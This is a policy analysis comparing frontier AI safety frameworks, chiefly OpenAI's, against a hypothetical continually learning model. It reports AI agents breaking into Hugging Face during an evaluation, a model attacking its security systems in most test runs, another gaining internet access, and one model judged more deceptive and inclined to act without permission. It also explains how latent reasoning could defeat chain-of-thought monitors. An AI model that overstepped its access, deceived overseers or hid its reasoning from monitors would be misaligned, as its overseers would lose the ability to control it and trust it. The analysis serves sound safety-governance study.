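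| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

None of these levels depends on a system's architecture or training compute. The self-improvement levels require the model itself to cause the acceleration, so, as under Anthropic's policy, faster progress from a human discovery would not meet them by itself.

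At all three Critical levels, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule would matter a great deal if a new method produced a very dangerous system in one step, because it covers the case where suitable safeguards don't exist yet. Google DeepMind's framework has no comparable stop, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. OpenAI can resume development once it has specified the safeguards, but it must apply them as development continues, and it judges for itself whether they are good enough.

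### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify how the capability could lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale described above.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those people, using tools such as those of 2021.
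- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

The criteria apply to capabilities, not methods, so the hypothetical Wren's help with pathogens already falls under a Tracked Category. A danger outside the three categories is harder to cover. Suppose many copies of Wren shared what they learned from different customers and together began to act in ways no single copy did. Staff might suspect that this was dangerous without being able to say how it would kill thousands of people. They would also have no test for it, since existing tests examine one system at a time. Even a serious risk could therefore fail the first two criteria because the method was new.

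OpenAI has somewhere to put such a risk. Its Research Categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. There are five of them:

- acting for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests
- surviving and replicating independently
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better measurements and publish summaries where feasible, but these categories have no High or Critical level. Some of them affect a release only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category, in which case the safeguards must also withstand the ability that the Research Category covers. A system that was dangerous only in ways outside the Tracked Categories could therefore pass every formal test.

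How well a risk can be measured can affect how the framework classifies it. Version 2 moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

OpenAI has applied the criteria more loosely to self-improvement, which it tracks because an acceleration in AI that is hard to follow could have severe, "hard-to-predict" consequences. It evidently does not need to know in advance exactly what the harm would be. A new method that was improving very fast might qualify for tracking on similar grounds.

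It is reasonable to ask that a risk be measurable, because a threshold nobody can measure will not reliably trigger anything. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards, but the first system of a new kind will have neither. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's staff can already act without good measurements by assuming a cautious upper limit on its ability. OpenAI could extend that practice to new kinds of risk, but version 2 of the framework does not say that it will.

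### Which systems it must test

The testing rule covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not address. OpenAI lists four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, including significant ones used only inside the company
- existing models whose conditions of use change so much that the earlier reports no longer apply
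- small updates or distilled models (smaller models trained to copy larger ones) with unexpectedly large gains in capability

Since these are only examples, a new kind of system does not have to match any of them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides unclear cases. The second example also partly covers a gap left by Google DeepMind's framework, where the only firm deadline for a full assessment is a model's first outside release. But it might not cover Wren. If Wren only matched the previous best model at a tenth of the cost, it would not advance the frontier, and staff might use it for months before the planned release required a test.

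OpenAI first tests a model with automated evaluations, which measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. It sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, and if a model scores lower, the advisory group may recommend no further action. These scores could be misleading for Wren, because the link between a test result and real danger may differ from one kind of system to another. The group can also ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. Such studies examine the danger more directly and would carry over better to a new kind of system, but someone has to doubt the automated results before one is requested.

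### Who can change the framework

OpenAI says it will update the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns "significant new information", which could include a new method. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

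OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. The clause doesn't require revisions, so OpenAI may have held the review and left the text unchanged. In an emergency, such as a sudden change in how the company understands a model's safety, the group can fast-track a report. This is useful for any surprise, but it speeds up decisions about a risk, not changes to the framework.

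There is also some doubt about who does the daily work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### If a rival releases a dangerous system

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would do less to reduce it. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

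These conditions would be hard to meet after a paradigm shift. OpenAI would need to know what a competitor's unfamiliar system could do, perhaps without access to it, and how well the competitor had protected it. The requirement to remain more protective would also demand little of OpenAI if the competitor had almost no safeguards. The clause can allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards after a rival's breakthrough, but it does not require the company to test its own systems again or prepare for the new method. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

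### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The newer document covers less severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. But it applies only to models that fall under the two sets of rules, which use compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds.

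Its largest addition is a set of three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives people only in narrow situations where somebody has strongly prompted it to.
- **Tier 2:** the model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
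- **Tier 3:** the model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control.

Each of the upper two tiers combines great skill with the ability to avoid detection. Wren could have that ability without great skill, because monitors could not read its reasoning from the day it was built. If it worked less well than an expert, it would not fit Tier 2. The tiers were written for models that give monitors some reasoning to examine. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement, and does not attach particular safeguards to each one.

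Another provision would suit an unfamiliar system better. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must record why and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For Wren, the record could state that the case for safety applied only to what the system had learned by March. OpenAI must also decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. Like Microsoft's six-monthly check, this decision could come three months too late for Wren. For models under the European rules, a material change in ability can require an earlier update, but only once OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has happened.

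### Deadlines and causes for revision

The Frontier Governance Framework is more precise than the older document about how it can be changed. OpenAI must assess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates when the Californian law and the European code took effect. The advisory group, the head of preparedness and several other officials may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a committee of OpenAI's board and to the board of its Irish company. OpenAI must publish these changes, with reasons, within 30 days of the update.

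The section also lists reasons for an assessment, including changes in the law, incidents elsewhere in the industry, new safeguards, and "changes in frontier model capabilities and related technologies". The last comes close to naming a paradigm shift, since a new architecture would surely count as a related technology. The legal department considers these factors, but the document does not require an assessment to start by a certain date after any of them occurs. The 30 days start from the update, not from the event that made it necessary, so OpenAI could take most of a year to revise the document after a breakthrough and still meet every deadline.

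### July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week later. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through their tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to test and harden its research environments and to monitor more of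 what its models did.

The second surprise came from Astra's test results. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it added that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

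That run restarted on 28 August, and four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system.

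On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it described as a separate case. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

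### What the rules required and what OpenAI improvised

| Step in 2026 | What the Preparedness Framework already required | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the July incident | A review of safeguards that seemed not to be working | The pause |
| Stricter controls on Astra, 7 August | Safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical | The content of those controls |
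| Wider monitoring, by 18 August | Safeguards against misalignment when staff use a High cyber model on a large scale | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Hold on the largest run, until 28 August | Safeguards during development, if OpenAI forecast that future versions of Astra would be Critical | More evidence of aligned behaviour before the run went ahead |

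The framework was useful in August because it already contained a description of the danger, written more than a year earlier, and a rule that applied before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

Version 2 of the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls, and some of Astra's training continued. The company could argue that announcing those controls satisfied the condition. But version 2 sets out detailed security practices only for High models, so outsiders had no written Critical standard to check the new controls against. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any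 model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

Much of the response was therefore new. The wider monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework, but set no deadline. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the breach was not the only reason for the response, and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

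OpenAI was willing to stop expensive work within days, before a rule required this. That is encouraging because existing rules may fit badly in a paradigm shift. But these surprises concerned behaviour and capability, not how the models were built. Astra was produced by reinforcement learning, like the reasoning models before it, so OpenAI could compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests and its monitors could examine Astra's chain of thought. With Wren, staff would have to invent the tests and the monitoring while deciding whether to stop. The July incident also went unnoticed for a week even though the models were familiar, and a developer is unlikely to do better with a system whose normal behaviour it has not yet learned.

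Even experience with familiar models can mislead. In one set of tests after the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Within a month, Astra's intended successor did worse on alignment, even though the paradigm had not changed.

### Safety cases for training

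On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company called the safety-case standard "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

Version 2 requires a report on safeguards before OpenAI releases a High-capability model. The new proposal calls for a safety argument earlier, during training, when a sudden gain from a new technique would first appear. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines as covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating and keep tamper-proof records of what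 agents do. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block further progress.

The guidelines would also change who can stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that each reviewer should have a veto. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. A veto would be especially useful for an unfamiliar system, because one sceptic could stop the run without persuading the chief executive. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

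The proposal's main weakness in a paradigm shift is its scope. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. The rule as worded would not apply if Wren's developer trained it in some other way, and what Wren learned from customers after March might count as deployment. OpenAI could fix this by requiring a safety case before any training that might substantially increase a frontier system's abilities. Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough even for present models, but thought fully carrying it out would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

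By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. That precaution would work for many kinds of system, since it does not depend on understanding how the system works internally.

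OpenAI's latest proposal depends more on the current paradigm. After an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki on 22 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Like the similar measure Anthropic proposed in 2023, perplexity might give no meaningful figure for Wren, which could then pass a threshold unnoticed. The proposal also includes other evaluations and would make monitorability the priority at the first threshold, where Wren would probably fail.

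## Frameworks from other developers

METR's comparison of frontier AI safety frameworks, updated on 9 December 2025, covers nine companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the nine have since published new versions of their frameworks: Microsoft in February 2026, Meta in April and xAI in June. None of these versions describes what the company would do if a new way of building AI replaced the current one, though Meta's comes closest.

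The table's rows for Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic are based on the passages that METR quotes. METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung but does not compare them.

| Developer and version | What thresholds describe | What triggers testing | Revision clause | New methods or unforeseen capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2, 7 April 2026 | Outcomes, with some benchmark scores | New frontier models; results above expectations; the end of training | At least every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines the framework | "Unknown unknowns"; novel risks; training changes that make a model harder to interpret |
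| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Risk tiers, left undefined | Public release; once a year; updates, incidents or changed risk | "Periodically"; expects changes as capabilities expand | Emerging areas of risk; no new methods |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Abilities, after screening by benchmark | Stages of training; deployment; every six months | Discussion at least every 12 months; advances in evaluation and safeguards | Uncertainty over which capabilities will emerge |
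| Amazon, in METR's 2025 list | Abilities | Training; release; major updates | At least once a year; significant technological developments | Technological developments, in the revision clause |
| NVIDIA, in METR's 2025 list | None found | None found | "Regularly"; new findings, threats and advances | None found |
| Cohere, first version, February 2025 | None found | Final checks before release | As best practices develop; no interval | None found |
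| G42, in METR's 2025 list | Abilities | Throughout a model's life | Outside review once a year; update when a model reaches a threshold | Biological design tools |
| Naver, in METR's 2025 list | None found | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | "Continuously"; changing environments; no interval | Technological advances, in general terms |
| Magic, in METR's 2025 list | Abilities | A score of 50% on a coding benchmark; release of a model beyond the coding frontier | May raise its benchmark threshold if evidence shows this is safe; no interval | None found |

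### xAI's benchmark thresholds

xAI, which develops the Grok models, tried to express its limits as test scores. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) proposed a threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, but left the figure as "X%" and suggested 15% as an example. Expert virologists score 22.1% on average. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on 20 August, set a firm limit on dishonesty. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated it on 30 December. Under that version, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

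MASK uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to lie. A model that contradicts its earlier answer counts as dishonest, and one that did so 49% of the time would have been within xAI's limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That seems largely right, because a model could answer honestly in conversation and still sabotage its work as an agent.

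The hypothetical Wren could score as less honest or more honest than it is. Because it keeps learning, its beliefs might change between the two questions, and it would appear to have lied when it had not. It might also give the same false answer both times and appear honest. Today's models could also repeat a false answer, but their developers can look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning.

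The limit on restricted questions would work better for Wren, because a refusal is easy to recognise from any kind of system. But the limit covers only the questions on xAI's list, and a result from March would not show how Wren answered in June.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits both figures and does not replace them with any other numerical benchmark limit. xAI now compares a model with risk tiers that it does not define, allows a safety margin and makes an overall judgement. It can no longer approve an unfamiliar system just because the system scored well on an unsuitable test, but the change also stops outsiders from checking whether a model met the company's limit.

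xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. If it assessed Wren in March, the next full assessment would be due nine months after Wren became dangerous. The company may run smaller evaluations sooner, for example if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have changed. But the framework does not make these evaluations compulsory.

### Scores that decide whether anyone looks further

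A developer can also miss a danger earlier, if a model's benchmark scores are too low to trigger the tests that would have found it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model is high risk, for instance, if it gives someone with a science education meaningful help to make and deliver a known biological weapon. But Microsoft tests for this only if the model first shows frontier capabilities on general benchmarks, which cover reasoning, mathematics and science, long texts, spatial understanding, planning and software engineering.

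This screening works if general ability and dangerous ability rise together, as they largely have in language models. If Wren were mediocre at all six but learned laboratory biology from its customers, Microsoft could repeat the screening every six months and find Wren harmless each time. Microsoft says general benchmarks are "currently" the most useful early indicator, and it intends to screen more directly for dangerous capabilities as the tests improve. It also prefers benchmarks on which the best models score below 70%, which leaves room for a sudden improvement to show in the scores.

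Microsoft might not even screen Wren. It now screens models that fall under frontier AI laws such as California's and the European Union's, which use compute thresholds, and Wren needed little compute. Microsoft also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned, but it defines "substantially" as using more than a third of the original model's compute.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has an even narrower test. It promised to add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run. If the evaluations were not ready by then, it would stop development until they were. The rule is firm for a coding model, but Magic also lists help with biological weapons among its threats, and a system could be good at biology and still score below 50% on LiveCodeBench. Wren also could not be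 tested at the end of training, because its training has no end.

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold. This is reasonable when both models are of the same kind, but the presumption is much weaker for a new kind of model, because the same score might correspond to a different level of danger. G42 does mention one different kind of AI, biological design tools, which help scientists design molecules and organisms. It admits that researchers have done less work on testing these tools and calls it critical to develop new measures.

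The South Korean internet company Naver still has a trigger like the ones the three largest developers abandoned. It aims to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold, and it treats the amount of computing as a possible indicator of that growth. The compute indicator would miss Wren, but the three-month schedule would still call for a test in June. That test might not cover pathogens, because the schedule is for loss-of-control risks. METR also finds no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, so it is unclear what result would count as too dangerous.

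NVIDIA also has a source of warning that does not depend on scores: its staff interview engineering teams about their intuitions and early signs of risk. If a system were built with a new method, its developers would probably be the first to notice strange behavior. But METR finds no capability thresholds or testing schedule in NVIDIA's framework, so the interviews would not lead to any particular test.

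### Meta starts from the harm

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, 7 April 2026) begins with the outcomes the company wants to prevent. One is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. Meta's staff and outside experts describe scenarios that could lead to this outcome, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory work. They then list the abilities a model would need to contribute to each scenario, and they design tests for those abilities. A model reaches the High threshold if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of these scenarios.

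Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes are more stable than any particular model's capabilities, which will change as technology develops. This is a good reason to start from outcomes. An epidemic would do the same harm whether the attackers had help from a language model or from Wren.

But Meta still has to measure a model's contribution, and its tests are more closely tied to familiar systems. In one test, Meta gives a model simple hacking puzzles and allows ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and does not require more realistic tests. A 75% chance of solving a puzzle within ten attempts corresponds to about 13% per attempt, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This threshold is cautious for models that learn simple skills before hard ones, but a system trained on whole company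 networks might be good at real intrusions despite being poor at small puzzles.

Meta also uses named benchmarks. For models that can do certain difficult tasks, it gives a score of at least 40% on MASK as one example of an acceptable result. Meta may revise this figure and also considers other evidence, so MASK matters less in its framework than it did in xAI's.

Meta's framework covers general-purpose generative models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It also covers models, whatever their training compute, that are likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous. The framework could therefore cover a model built with a new method that uses little compute.

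Meta tries to predict a model's abilities by comparing it with similar models, based partly on the compute it needs. This method would probably greatly underestimate Wren's abilities. But Meta also compares actual performance with its expectations throughout development and uses the results to decide when to test further, so Wren's unexpectedly good results would be a reason to investigate.

The rules are less helpful after a model is released. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after a "non-material" modification, even one that increases its capabilities in a risk area. Wren would improve through many small changes, each of which might look non-material. Meta does require a new report when it releases an existing model with changes that materially increase its capabilities, but perhaps no single day of Wren's learning would count as such a release.

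The strongest provision in the nine frameworks is part of Meta's definition of Critical risk. The definition covers "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize" or limit with current methods, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release. Meta may then continue development only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the first months of a new paradigm, a developer would need this caution about risks it does not understand.

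Other parts of Meta's framework weaken this protection. A model counts as Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, but the wording on novel risks covers only models that would be essential to carrying out such a scenario. Meta includes a risk only if it can describe a plausible route to catastrophe and simulate part of it, so a risk that nobody understands might be left out, as under OpenAI's criteria. Meta has also changed the instruction for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and it promises to secure their weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and to wait until its safeguards are adequate. This promise applies only to risks that Microsoft has identified, whereas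 Meta's wording also covers risks that Meta cannot yet measure.

Meta also counts it as a possible loss of control if AI development accelerates so much that new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. A human discovery could cause this as easily as automated research could, so the scenario avoids the question of cause that complicates Anthropic's threshold. However, Meta's main test for it is whether a model can do the work of a senior research engineer or substantially accelerate AI progress.

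Meta promises a public report for each major release that discloses, among other things, "changes to the training process that reduce interpretability". If Meta had built Wren, it would probably have to disclose that monitors could not read the model's reasoning. The commitment requires only disclosure, but it would at least tell outsiders that the system was unusual. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta published a report on its Muse Spark model together with the new framework.

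The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not in METR's comparison, also considers factors outside the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies version 1.0 of a framework that the laboratory developed with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It analyses each risk by the environment where people use the system, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. A change in how AI is built need not alter the first two, but evaluators might need new tests for the third. The report covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI research that escapes human control.

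### Promises to revise

All nine companies expect to update their frameworks, but only Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 set an interval, a year in each case. Amazon's clause fits a paradigm shift best because the company will not only revisit its framework at least annually but also update it as needed "in connection with significant technological developments". Wren's architecture would surely qualify, and an employee who thought the framework was out of date could point to that wording. Amazon would still decide what was significant and when an update was needed.

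xAI has the weakest provision, which reads "We will review this Framework periodically". It expects to make significant changes as its models become more capable, but it sets no deadline for them. It will, however, review its security goal for protecting its models at least every year. Cohere and Naver are about as vague. Cohere will update its framework as it develops new best practices, and Naver will update its own to keep up with changing environments.

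A statement that a document will evolve is hard to break because it sets no deadline. If xAI had not reviewed its framework two years after Wren appeared, it could still argue that the review was coming. With a yearly deadline, anyone could see after twelve months that the company was late. A yearly deadline also limits the delay when nobody recognises a change as important. If a shift is equally likely at any point in the year, the next review will be six months away on average, and never more than twelve.

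A framework can name an event that brings its review forward, which works best when people can easily agree that the event has happened. G42 promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the existing one. That event is fairly clear and does not depend on how the model works. "Significant technological developments" is vaguer, but it could apply while a new method was still in the laboratory and no model had reached a threshold. Promising both scheduled and event-triggered reviews would protect a company against a slow change that nobody noticed and a fast one that could not wait for the next scheduled review.

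Even a commitment with a deadline may require very little. Microsoft promises "an explicit discussion" of possible improvements, which could end without any change. It used to promise one every six months, but in February 2026 it lengthened the interval to twelve months to match its legal obligations. That doubled the average wait between an unexpected change and the next discussion from three months to six. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set no date for an update, and the second came fourteen months later. Meta now commits to an update at least every twelve months, confirmed by its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

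California's Senate Bill 53 makes up for some of the vaguer clauses by requiring large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. xAI said in December 2025 that its framework complied with that law. The frameworks also influence legislation, which *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as using them as a source and point of reference. If companies do only what the law requires and lawmakers take their standards from the companies, companies may end up promising no more than a yearly review.

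The European Union's Code of Practice also requires an assessment when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". Meta's clause is similar but leaves out "will be". Under the Code, a promising method could prompt an assessment before anyone had built a powerful system with it, while Meta could argue that its clause did not yet apply. Meta partly closes this gap by requiring each update to take into account how the company expects to develop and use models over the next twelve months. No clause in the table sets a deadline for finishing a revision after something triggers it.

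## Safeguards that depend on readable reasoning

One change that could make a framework outdated has already begun. In the week OpenAI released Astra, the technology site The Information reported that the company had designed part of the model to reason without writing anything down, which is known as latent reasoning (recounted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Capability thresholds still apply to a model like this, because a system that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous if nobody can read its reasoning. But developers use written reasoning to check what a system is trying to do, and some of their safeguards would stop working without it.

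### Why people can monitor a chain of thought

A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, then predicts the next word from the result. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that modern frontier models probably have around 100 layers. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and run the stack again with that text as part of its input. A reasoning model repeats this until it has an answer.

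Developers had models reason in writing because it made them more capable, but it also left a record that people can read. On a hard task, a model has to write down some of its work to make progress. If it writes that it is going to break into a website, a monitor can flag the plan before the model acts. People cannot read the millions of pages that thousands of systems produce, so developers have other AI models do most of the reading, and those models make mistakes.

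A model's written reasoning is also useful after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face.

Models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment of April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it, so those figures may understate how faithful the reasoning was. Monitoring written reasoning is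 more reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps.

### How a looped transformer reasons

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, can reason with less written text. The model runs the same block of layers several times, with each pass starting from the output of the previous one. That output is a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese". The model turns it into a word only after the last pass.

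Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs the middle 40 four times. It then does 220 layers of processing before it writes each word, instead of 100. If it ran those 40 layers 100 times, it would do 4,060, which is about as many steps in a row as an ordinary 100-layer model takes to write 40 words. The amount of reasoning that people can no longer read therefore depends on the number of passes, which a developer can raise gradually.

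Looping is attractive partly because a vector can hold far more information than a word. A word chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can carry up to 80,000 bits. Looping also saves money because, according to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. And if part of the reasoning is hidden, competitors find it harder to copy a model by training on its output.

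In reply to The Information's report, Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so it is much easier to monitor than the hypothetical Wren, which writes none. Other developers may also adopt looping. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report that relies on TechCrunch's account of The Information's story, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, warning that OpenAI could increase the looping until nobody could monitor the model's reasoning at all.

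### What Google DeepMind dropped from its framework

Google DeepMind has linked readable reasoning to a capability level more directly than any other developer. In version 3.1 of its framework, it promises to apply "additional safeguards (such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments)" if the risk from internal use of a model at the Stealth and Situational Awareness level is unacceptable. It does not specify what it would do if a model's reasoning could no longer be monitored.

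The previous version did address that case. In September 2025, Google DeepMind suggested an automated monitor for a model's "explicit reasoning (e.g. chain-of-thought output)". The concern was instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out what steps would serve a goal, possibly including deceiving its overseers. Google DeepMind wrote that once a model could do this effectively "in ways that cannot be monitored", "additional mitigations may be warranted". It said that developing these mitigations was an area of active research.

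| | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the provisions | "Illustrative only" | Part of the main framework |
| Model that might evade basic oversight | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Tracked level, in nearly the same words |
| Model that might undermine control even while people monitor its output | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | No separate level |
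| Role of chain-of-thought monitoring | One possible safeguard | One example of a safeguard |
| If monitoring no longer works | More safeguards "may be warranted"; "future work" | No specific provision |

The change log for version 3.1 records that the company merged its exploratory section on misalignment into a larger one, but not that it dropped the second level. The April update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that announces both versions, also omits the removal of that level.

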